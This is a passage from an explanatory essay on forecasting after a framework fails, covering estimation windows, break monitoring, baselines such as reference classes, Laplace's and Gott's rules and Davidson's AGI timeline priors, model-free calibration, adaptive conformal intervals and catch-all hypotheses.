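The formula gives the best window only if the forecaster knows the date and size of the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, plugging in estimates of both generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated date. The estimated dates were often inaccurate. When a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the average estimate was 62.

A forecaster who averages over windows doesn't need to estimate either quantity. They make one forecast from the latest reading, another from the latest two, and so on back to the start of the data, then average the forecasts. The newest readings appear in the most windows, so they get the most weight. With ten readings, the latest gets 29% of the weight and the oldest 1%. The table applies this method to the earlier example, with five readings on each side of the possible break and s = 2.

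| Data used | Error if no shift | Error if shift is 1 | Error if shift is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five readings | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All ten readings | 0.40 | 0.65 | 2.65 |
| Average over ten windows | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Averaging is never the best choice here, but it avoids the large error from keeping all the data after a big shift. In *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2010) compared averaging with using the whole sample, for samples of 100 readings. Averaging raised the error by only about 1% of the noise variance when there was no break, and typically lowered it by about a third of that variance when the mean had shifted by one standard deviation, the largest shift they tried. Averaging also beat using only the data after an estimated break, except at that largest shift. When they forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, averaging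 had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

Pesaran and Timmermann found similar results in simulations. Estimating the date of a large break helped forecasts, but when the break was small, it was better to treat the date as unknown.

### Does looking for breaks pay?

Eklund and colleagues compared monitoring for breaks with rules that simply give recent data more weight. In their simulations, the forecaster began running a CUSUM test at period 100, and a break came at period 110. After an alarm, the forecaster waited five periods and then gradually switched to a model estimated only on later data. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to those of a model that used all the data and ignored the break, so figures below 1 are improvements.

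| Method | No shift | Shift from 0 to 0.4 | Shift from 0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Averaging over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Last 20 readings only | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

Monitoring did little harm because it had little effect. Detecting a break takes time, and collecting new data takes more, but adapting would help most during those periods.

Real data gave similar results. For 94 British economic series, monitoring cut the error by 2% to 3% on average in two test periods between 1992 and 2008, while averaging over windows cut it by 8% to 10%. Monitoring was safer, though. At worst, it raised the error for a British series by 5% compared with ignoring breaks, while averaging raised it by as much as 30%. On 97 American series, which had far fewer detectable breaks, neither method helped much, and averaging raised the error by 3% in the earliest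 period.

Eklund and colleagues concluded that monitoring was hard to recommend because its gains were small. They used revised data, and their results depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as the five-period wait. They also left out methods that add the last error to the forecast or difference the model, so the study does not show how monitoring compares with them.

### Forecasting a break in advance

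All of these methods react to a break after it has begun. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for predicting one:

1. The break is predictable.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. That information is available when the forecaster needs it.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to select the right model.
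6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, with a sound measure of their uncertainty.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami illustrates the conditions. Once the undersea earthquake had happened, it was possible to predict from physics where and when the waves would strike. The Pacific already had sensors that could supply the necessary data, but the Indian Ocean did not, so the third condition was not met. The 2008 financial crisis was harder to predict. Some causes, such as subprime lending and high leverage, were visible beforehand, but the scale of banks' off-balance-sheet loans emerged only later. The decision to let Lehman Brothers fail may not have been predictable at all.

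The relevant information may also lie outside the usual model. British demand for money shifted after a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and past data on prices and incomes would not have revealed that law. Adding another economic variable to the model helps only if that variable shifts early enough before the break for the forecaster to use it.

A successful warning can also look like a mistake, because people may act on it and prevent the break. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who avoids a crash after having the brakes repaired, and so has no reason to complain to the garage.

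They admit that they have no clear-cut economic example of a break that was forecast in advance. If prediction fails, they next suggest forecasting the rest of the transition once it is under way and, as a last resort, using a robust device.

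## Where does a baseline come from when no model is accepted?

Robust devices and break tests need a long run of comparable figures. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall, or when engineers will build a new kind of machine, may have neither such figures nor a theory that experts accept. They can still start from a *baseline*, a simple forecast that needs no accepted theory and that any better-informed forecast must beat. It may come from the latest figure, similar past cases, a count of failures so far, or how long something has already lasted. All of these rest on assumptions, which are easy to overlook because they aren't written down in a model.

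### No change, or more of the same

The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast. An alternative extends the latest change, so that the forecast for h periods ahead is

y(t) + h(y(t) − y(t−1)).

Suppose weekly cases of a disease run 100, 120, 140 and 160, then fall by 20 a week. One week ahead, a forecast of no change is always wrong by 20. A forecast that extends the latest trend is exactly right one week ahead, unless it is made at the peak, when people most need a forecast. At the peak, the trend forecast is wrong by 40 one week ahead and by 160 four weeks ahead, compared with 20 and 80 for the no-change forecast.

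The record of past changes can supply a probability, which neither rule gives by itself. If cases more than doubled in 6 of the last 60 four-week periods, the baseline chance that they will more than double in the next four weeks is 10%. This assumes that future changes will be about as large as past ones.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested such a baseline against dozens of modelling teams. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts of reported cases. Its baseline was a flat line at the latest week's count, with a range of uncertainty based on how far such forecasts had missed before. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the flat line for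 individual states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. (The authors write in their abstract that most forecasts beat the baseline, but their results show otherwise.)

Most teams did worst when cases were changing fast. They generally forecast too few cases on the way up and too many on the way down, and they most often forecast a clear rise when cases were peaking. The flat line also missed the rises and falls, but it beat most teams in those phases because its range of uncertainty was wider. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but coverage dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the outcome in most places fell outside the 95% range of the Hub's combined forecast even one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month.

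The Hub's combined forecast, the median of all the submissions, beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. One other forecast, a team's hand-weighted mix of machine-learning models, beat the baseline in every phase it covered, but the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its forecasts did not cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

Teams did better when they had information that the latest figure lacked. Most beat the baseline when forecasting deaths, probably because reported cases gave them early warning. No such signal preceded turning points in cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a rare exception, in which two detailed simulations predicted a downturn in Polish cases. Both teams relied heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland.

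### Similar cases

A *reference class* is a group of past cases judged similar enough to the present one for their frequencies to serve as a first estimate. If 6 of 40 comparable governments fell within a year, the baseline is 15%.

Planners of large projects use the same idea for costs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people who estimate from the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic, and should take an "outside view" based on how similar projects turned out. Suppose the final costs of ten earlier rail lines differed from their estimates by −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 150%. For a new line estimated at £100 million, a budget of £125 million would be enough if the difference matched any of the five lowest figures, and £160 million would be enough for any of the eight lowest.

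This is *reference class forecasting*, which has been the standard correction for British transport costs since 2004, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* examined 107 major projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced, though other things may also have changed over those years. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concluded instead that the method did not make estimates more accurate.

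*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers. Most of the comparisons it describes, including one on 420 Turkish building projects, favour reference classes over conventional methods. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, perhaps because the existing estimates were fairly accurate. Some critics blame overruns on complexity and uncertainty more than on optimism. Forecasters can use a baseline without settling that dispute, provided the frequency of past overruns applies to the next project.

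Choosing the reference class is the harder problem. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average cost overruns of 40% for rail, 73% for information technology and 157% for Olympic Games. A planner costing the computer systems for an Olympics could defend using either of the last two figures. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and usually regard it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, even the interpretation that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling the baseline a judgement.

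The problem gets worse when a framework has failed, because deciding which cases are similar takes some idea of what matters. An analyst in the 1980s could have classed the Soviet Union with communist states, multinational empires or nuclear powers, and the failed framework may have made one of those classes seem natural. Narrowing the class doesn't always help either. It may reduce bias, but it leaves fewer cases and so a noisier estimate, as discarding old data does after a break.

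One option is to average the probabilities from several reference classes. Suppose three classes give an event a 5%, 10% and 30% chance, for an average of 15%. If the event happens, the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.734 and the 15% forecast scores 0.723. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.034 and 0.023. Averaging lowers the score by about 0.012 either way, which is the variance of the three probabilities. It is therefore better than picking a class at random, but worse than picking the best one, if the forecaster knew which it was. Over many predictions, the outcomes help show which classifications work. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, although they cannot solve it for a single case.

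When there are too few similar cases to count, forecasters often reach for an analogy, and it is easy to choose one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried to make this more disciplined. Experts listed all the analogies they could think of, rated each one's similarity to the current case, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of that case. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derived the forecast.

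In eight conflict situations, 46% of these forecasts were accurate, compared with 32% for unaided experts, who did little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so we can't tell from this result how well the procedure would work for anyone else. Unaided experts were no more accurate when they were confident. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that gap could be due to chance.

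### Events that have never happened

Counting cases gives an awkward answer for an event that has never happened, because zero out of 60 is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a solution called the *rule of succession*. If an event has happened k times in n trials, its chance on the next trial is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start. Its estimate is the share of successes after adding one success and one failure to the record. After 60 years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is 1/62, or 1.6%.

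Laplace's own example was the sunrise. After about 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun won't rise tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) includes a well-known absurd result in which the rule gives a 10-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. The rule fails here because the yearly chance of death isn't constant, and because the rule leaves out much of what people know about ageing.

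The answer also depends on whether the forecaster allows that the event may be impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the biologist's variant of Laplace's rule, which allows for this. If the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the event can never happen, its chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2)² instead of Laplace's 1/(n + 2). After 60 years without the event, that is 1 in 3,844, or 0.03%, which is 62 times lower than Laplace's figure.

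Laplace's rule is also far too optimistic about difficult projects. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. If each year since the field of AI was founded in 1956 counts as one trial, the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. If each month counts as a trial, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

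Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, using common sense and reference classes. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v),

where a smaller v means that failures lower the estimate faster. Davidson usually sets v to 1. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then m/(N + n + m − 1).

Suppose a forecaster gave some invention a 1 in 300 chance of appearing in the first year, and 60 years have passed without it. The yearly chance is now 1 in 360, and the chance within the next 20 years is 20/379, or 5.3%. Laplace's rule would give 20/81, or 25%. The 60 failures barely change the forecaster's first estimate because the forecaster already expected a long wait.

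The answer therefore depends mostly on N. Davidson considered four reference classes for AGI. Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build suggested a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested 1 in 170, and the rarity of inventions that transform society suggested less than 1 in 130. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak, weighed them informally, and chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

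The start date matters too. The table gives Davidson's figures for the chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

There is an argument for each date. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable in about 2000, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols around 1650, and people have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began. Starting from the earliest date gives tiny probabilities because a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson gave less weight to years with fewer people or slower progress, the 0.22% probability, which assumes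 a first-year chance of 1 in 300, rose to about 3%.

Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Research effort and computing were both growing unusually fast, so measuring trials by either one would put many more of them before 2036 than counting calendar years would. Part of the increase for computing comes from giving half the weight to a start in 2000. Averaging over the definitions of a trial, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson got 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. A forecaster who reports only the 8% leaves out most of the assumptions that determined it.

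The method also ignores progress. It would give the same estimate for a team with a nearly finished machine and a team with no idea where to begin if both had failed for 60 years. Davidson lists this among its weaknesses, and forecasts based on trends in AI capability try to account for progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the method mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may share the same errors. That review puts the method's central estimates for AGI between the 2030s and the middle of the century, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's central estimate of a 20% chance by 2100.

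### How long something has lasted

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of that life had passed, the remaining three quarters would last 24 years. If three quarters had passed, the remaining quarter would last 2⅔ years. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott (1993) published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

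Under Gott's rule, something has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. The 95% range for its remaining life is 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

The rule is close to Laplace's. It gives the eight-year-old Wall a 20/28 (71%) chance of ending within 20 years, while Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 20/29 (69%). Because the two rules are so similar, their agreement is not independent support for a forecast.

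In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objected that the argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Gott did know the Wall's age, so he should have started from what he believed about how long such walls last, and ruled out lifetimes shorter than eight years. This method gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². That assumption is reasonable when nobody can identify a typical time scale for the thing, and Caves thinks that is rare.

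Gott's rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. Both chances are clearly too high, but such errors are harder to see for less familiar things. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. If established journals instead close at a constant rate, with an average remaining life of 60 years, the chance is 13%.

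In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) gives a case in which a reference class did better than Gott's rule. The Chicago White Sox baseball team had not won the World Series since 1917, and in 1996 Gott gave a 95% chance that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule implied only a 10% chance of a win by then, whereas the assumption that every team was equally likely to win each year implied 26%.

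In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) defends the rule with a larger test, covering all 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 article appeared. By July 2003, he could settle 312 of the cases by assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. Of these, 295 (94.6%) fell within their 95% ranges. The calibration is very good, but the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, the range was 3 to 4,953 more days. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton stayed for 2,795 more. Gott accepts that such data can give narrower ranges, and recommends his rule for cases where they don't exist.

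Caves also offered Gott a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to his colleagues and picked out the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott replied that the oldest dogs were special by definition and that the rule should work for all 24 together. He may be right about the 24, but calibration over a whole group doesn't guarantee calibration for an identifiable part of it, and a forecaster who uses the rule always knows the age of the thing being forecast.

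Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see the marriage begin. The same exception applies to many questions people ask after a framework fails. When crowds fill the capital and prompt an analyst to ask how long the government will last, the analyst is not observing the government at a random moment.

### Is the baseline any good?

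A baseline should at least beat chance *out of sample*, meaning on cases not used to build it. For yes-or-no questions, chance means saying 50% every time. A baseline that passes this test can fail it after a break, as happened to the forecaster who kept saying 10% after the rate had risen to 40%. It is safer to also compare forecasts with a second baseline built only from recent cases.

Informed forecasts have to beat the baseline, and showing that they do takes more questions than most forecasters ever answer. Suppose a baseline gives each of a set of events a 10% chance, and an expert correctly says 20%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.17 and 0.16. Relative to the baseline, the expert gains 0.17 on each event that happens and loses 0.03 on each one that does not, so luck can easily hide an average lead of 0.01. The expected lead would reach twice its standard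 error only after about 256 independent questions.

A one-off event such as the first AGI provides only one outcome for testing a baseline, so the nearest substitute is to apply the same method to many other cases. Davidson did this roughly by supposing that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. A first-year chance above 1 in 100 for each would have implied more breakthroughs over the next decade than he found believable. This check can expose an absurd baseline, but it relies on Davidson's expectations rather than on what happened.

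## Can forecasts be calibrated without any model at all?

Every baseline in the previous section assumes that the future will resemble some part of the past. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that don't need this assumption. The forecaster records past errors and chooses each new forecast to offset them, and a proof guarantees long-run calibration whatever happens. These methods could help someone whose framework has just failed, but their guarantees are narrower than they first appear.

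### Why forecasters expect to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather, updates these probabilities correctly after each day's outcome, and announces the chance of rain tomorrow. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however poor the starting beliefs were.

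Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives a 50% chance that the next day's maximum will be higher. If 80% of days turn out warmer than the temperature named, anyone else would advise aiming higher. But under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day independently had a 50% chance of being warmer. The forecaster therefore has to treat the record as extraordinary bad luck, and cannot correct for it without contradicting those probabilities. The same is true of people who derive all their probabilities from one framework, so any reason to doubt the framework has to come from outside it.

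Dawid's result assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case without this feedback, where a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if the events seem independent of each other. Events in the same economy, for example, rarely meet this condition.

The forecaster's certainty is also misplaced. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a sequence that defeats any fixed rule. It rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

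### Calibration by randomising

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, got around this problem by having the forecaster pick each forecast partly at random. An opponent who controls the weather may then know the odds of each pick but can't know the pick itself. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". It appeared seven years after the first version.

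Foster and Hart's procedure shows how forecasts can be calibrated without any model. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. It has rained on 11 of the 20 days with a forecast of 40%, 3 more than the expected 8, and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 50%, 1 fewer than the expected 10. The forecaster now says 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾, so that the two gaps, weighted by these probabilities, cancel out.

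If it rains, the gap at 40% grows or the gap at 50% shrinks, depending on the pick. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The sum of the squared gaps is now 3² + 1² = 10. On average it increases by only about 0.4 in either case, so the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing one over the other. A slight variant of this procedure keeps the average long-run error to half the spacing between forecasts, here 5 points. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because the forecaster repairs the past record without predicting anything.

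Hart's proof is more abstract but shows how long calibration takes. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce the true chance of rain each day. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that one randomised strategy does as well against every opponent. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N. Reaching an error of 10 percentage points takes up to 1,000 forecasts, and reaching 1 point takes up to a million.

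Mathematicians have only recently improved on this rate. Under the original bound, the total error after $T$ forecasts grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Dai and Fishelson (2026) reduced the exponent to about 0.663 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Over a million forecasts, that would lower the bound by about 5%, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem also requires that the outcome not depend on the random pick. That is a safe assumption for rain but not for a bank run, because a published forecast of one may help to cause it. Foster and Hart show that a slightly weaker kind of calibration, which treats 69.9% and 70% as nearly the same forecast, can be achieved without randomising, even when people react to the forecast.

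### Following the best forecaster

A related method combines several forecasters without assuming that any of them is right. Each gets a weight of

exp(−learning rate × past loss),

where the loss is any measure of error between 0 and 1, added up over all rounds so far. The combined forecast is the weighted average. For losses such as the Brier score, where averaging forecasts is never worse than picking one at random, the total loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most

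ln(N)/η + ηT/8,

where η is the learning rate. The first term is the cost of finding out who is best, and faster learning reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to luck, and faster learning increases it. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.136. Each term is then about 17, so the excess is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round.

The Brier score allows a much better guarantee. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses a learning rate of 2 and a slightly more complicated way of combining the forecasts. With N forecasters, the total excess is then at most ln(N)/2, however many rounds there are. For ten forecasters, this limit is 1.15.

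Both guarantees compare the combination with the best single forecaster over the whole record, which is the wrong comparison after a break. In the earlier example, the chance rises from 10% to 40%, with 100 rounds on each side of the break. A forecaster who always says 10% and one who always says 40% both have an expected total Brier score of 42, while one who switched from 10% to 40% at the break would have an expected score of 33.

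With a learning rate of 2, the forecaster who says 40% has only about one 65-millionth of the other's weight when the break comes, and needs another 100 rounds to catch up. The combined forecast stays near 10% for most of those rounds, but it still meets its guarantee because neither forecaster did better overall.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adapted the method to cases where the best forecaster changes over time. One way to do this is for each forecaster to give a small share of their weight to the others after every round, so that nobody's weight falls to almost nothing. If the two forecasters in the example swap 1% of their weights each round, the one who says 40% keeps about 6% of the total weight during the calm period. After the break, this forecaster reaches equal weight in about 13 rounds instead of 100, if scores match their expected values. The drawback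 is that the average forecast in the calm period is about 12% instead of 10%.

Herbster and Warmuth compare their method with the best possible sequence of forecasters, chosen in hindsight. The extra loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of switches, and only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. But the method can only switch to a forecaster already in the group. If none of them had been forecasting anything near 40%, the method would have had no better forecast to switch to.

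### Intervals that widen after a miss

Many forecasts are ranges, such as a 90% interval for next month's inflation. *Conformal prediction* builds such an interval around the forecasts of any model by making it wide enough to have covered 90% of the model's past errors. This works if new errors resemble old ones, so it can fail after a break.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction. The forecaster uses an adjustable miss rate a(t), which starts at the target of 10%, and updates it after each outcome:

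a(t+1) = a(t) + g(target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With g = 0.05, a miss lowers a(t) by 0.045 and so widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005 and narrows the next interval slightly.

Suppose the first three intervals all miss. The setting falls from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. A negative setting produces an interval that contains every possible value, so it cannot miss. The next seven intervals are all like this, and their hits bring the setting back to zero.

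The same mechanism gives the guarantee. The setting can never go below −0.05 or above 1.05, and its distance from the starting point is proportional to the difference between the number of misses and 10% of the forecasts. There can therefore be at most 3 misses too many, or 19 too few. This guarantees that the miss rate is within 9.5 percentage points (19/200) of the target after 200 forecasts, and within about 1 point after 2,000.

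This count begins with the first forecast, so a calm period with few misses allows more misses in a later bad period. If the old model's intervals had been too wide for a while, the setting might have risen to 0.30 by the time of the break. Seven misses in a row could then follow before the interval became infinitely wide. A larger g would shorten such a run but make the intervals less steady.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a g of only 0.005. They show four stocks for which fixed intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage throughout. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, which are too long to show how the method did in the first weeks of the crisis.

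Holding the long-run miss rate so close to 10% also makes some intervals worse when nothing has changed. Someone who knew the true probabilities and gave perfect 90% intervals would expect 200 misses in 2,000 forecasts, with a standard deviation of about 13. The adaptive method with a g of 0.05 can exceed 200 misses by at most 3, so it must sometimes change an interval that was already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this harm is unavoidable if the guaranteed gap has to shrink faster than 1/√T. A looser guarantee need not slow how quickly the method approaches correct intervals when nothing is changing.

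In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) judge intervals by their chance of covering each outcome instead of by their average coverage over a long run. Their method tests for drift and stops using errors from before a detected change. They prove that its performance is close to the best possible, but the proof assumes that observations are independent, which is often untrue of economic data.

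### Where the guarantees are useful

A forecaster can meet any of these long-run targets without being informative. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a deliberately trivial method as a check. For 90% coverage, the method gives nine infinite intervals and one empty interval in every ten, so it is right exactly 90% of the time without using any data.

Calibrated probabilities can contain almost no information, like those of the meteorologist who always said 10%. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is as well calibrated as one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. Foster and Hart (2023) give this example in *Calibeating* and conclude that Brier scores, not calibration, should be the test of expertise, which applies to intelligence analysts as much as to weather forecasters.

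*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that methods that only correct past errors often converge to base rates. These methods therefore tend to resemble the forecaster who says 50%. Resolution has to come from information about the particular case. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster who has such information can remove calibration errors without losing resolution.

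Passing a stricter test does not prove much either. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test nearly always passes people who know the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass it almost every time by suitably randomising their forecasts.

The guarantees are most useful for frequent forecasts whose outcomes soon become known, such as daily temperatures, electricity demand or market volatility. The table shows how long adaptive intervals with a g of 0.05 would take to reach the two guarantees.

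| Forecasts | Gap of at most 9.5 points | Gap of at most about 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | 10 months | 8 years |
| Every week | 4 years | 38 years |
| Every quarter | 50 years | 500 years |

Slow feedback makes calibration even harder. If someone forecasts every trading day but each outcome takes a year to arrive, they will make about 250 more forecasts before they can adjust for the first miss. Weekly disease forecasts meet the conditions only partly, because an epidemic wave may end before the corrections catch up. Quarterly GDP forecasts fall far short of the conditions.

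There is no calibration guarantee for a single event, such as the fall of a particular government. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to ensure 90% coverage of even the next outcome is to give an interval that contains everything. An analyst can get more outcomes by pooling questions on many subjects, since these methods work even for unrelated events. But, as with Gott's rule, calibration over the whole pool does not ensure calibration on an identifiable part of it, such as the questions about a country whose politics have just changed.

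## How much probability belongs to explanations nobody has thought of?

An analyst forecasting a single event usually weighs several explanations of the situation. Bayes's rule divides probability among the explanations on the list according to how plausible each was beforehand and how well it predicted the evidence. The shares add up to 100% even if every explanation on the list is wrong. Suppose two explanations start at 50% each, and then an event occurs that had a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.00001 under the second. The first explanation's share rises to 99%, although it predicted the event very badly.

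The statistician George Barnard objected to Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Their discussion was published in 1962 and is excerpted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015).

### None of the above

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list of hypotheses. This leaves some belief for ideas still to come, but Bayes's rule also requires the catch-all's *likelihood*, the chance that the evidence would have occurred if the hypothesis were true. That number can be calculated from a named model, but the catch-all is a mixture of unknown theories. Its likelihood is the average of the evidence's chances under each theory, weighted by the theory's plausibility. Nobody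 knows those chances or weights, so Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability.

Suppose an analyst does so anyway, giving 90% to the named models together and 10% to the catch-all. A surprise then occurs that had a probability of 0.001 under the named models. If the analyst assumes that it had a probability of 0.05 under the catch-all, the catch-all's new share is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.85.

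The rise from 10% to 85% depends entirely on the assumed 0.05.

| Assumed chance of the surprise under the catch-all | Catch-all's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

The catch-all gains probability only if unknown theories would have made the surprise more likely than the named ones did. That is often plausible, but the surprise's low probability under the named theories isn't enough to show it. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, so a low probability alone is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

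An estimate of how likely the evidence is if the accepted theory is false can be far off if it ignores implausible rivals. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) examine why in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. Suppose the accepted theory has a 90% probability, a known rival has 9.9%, and a far-fetched idea has the remaining 0.1%. Suppose also that the evidence has a chance of 0.0001 under the rival and 0.5 under the far-fetched idea. If the accepted theory is false, the chance of the evidence is then about 0.005. Leaving out the far-fetched idea would make that figure about 50 times too low.

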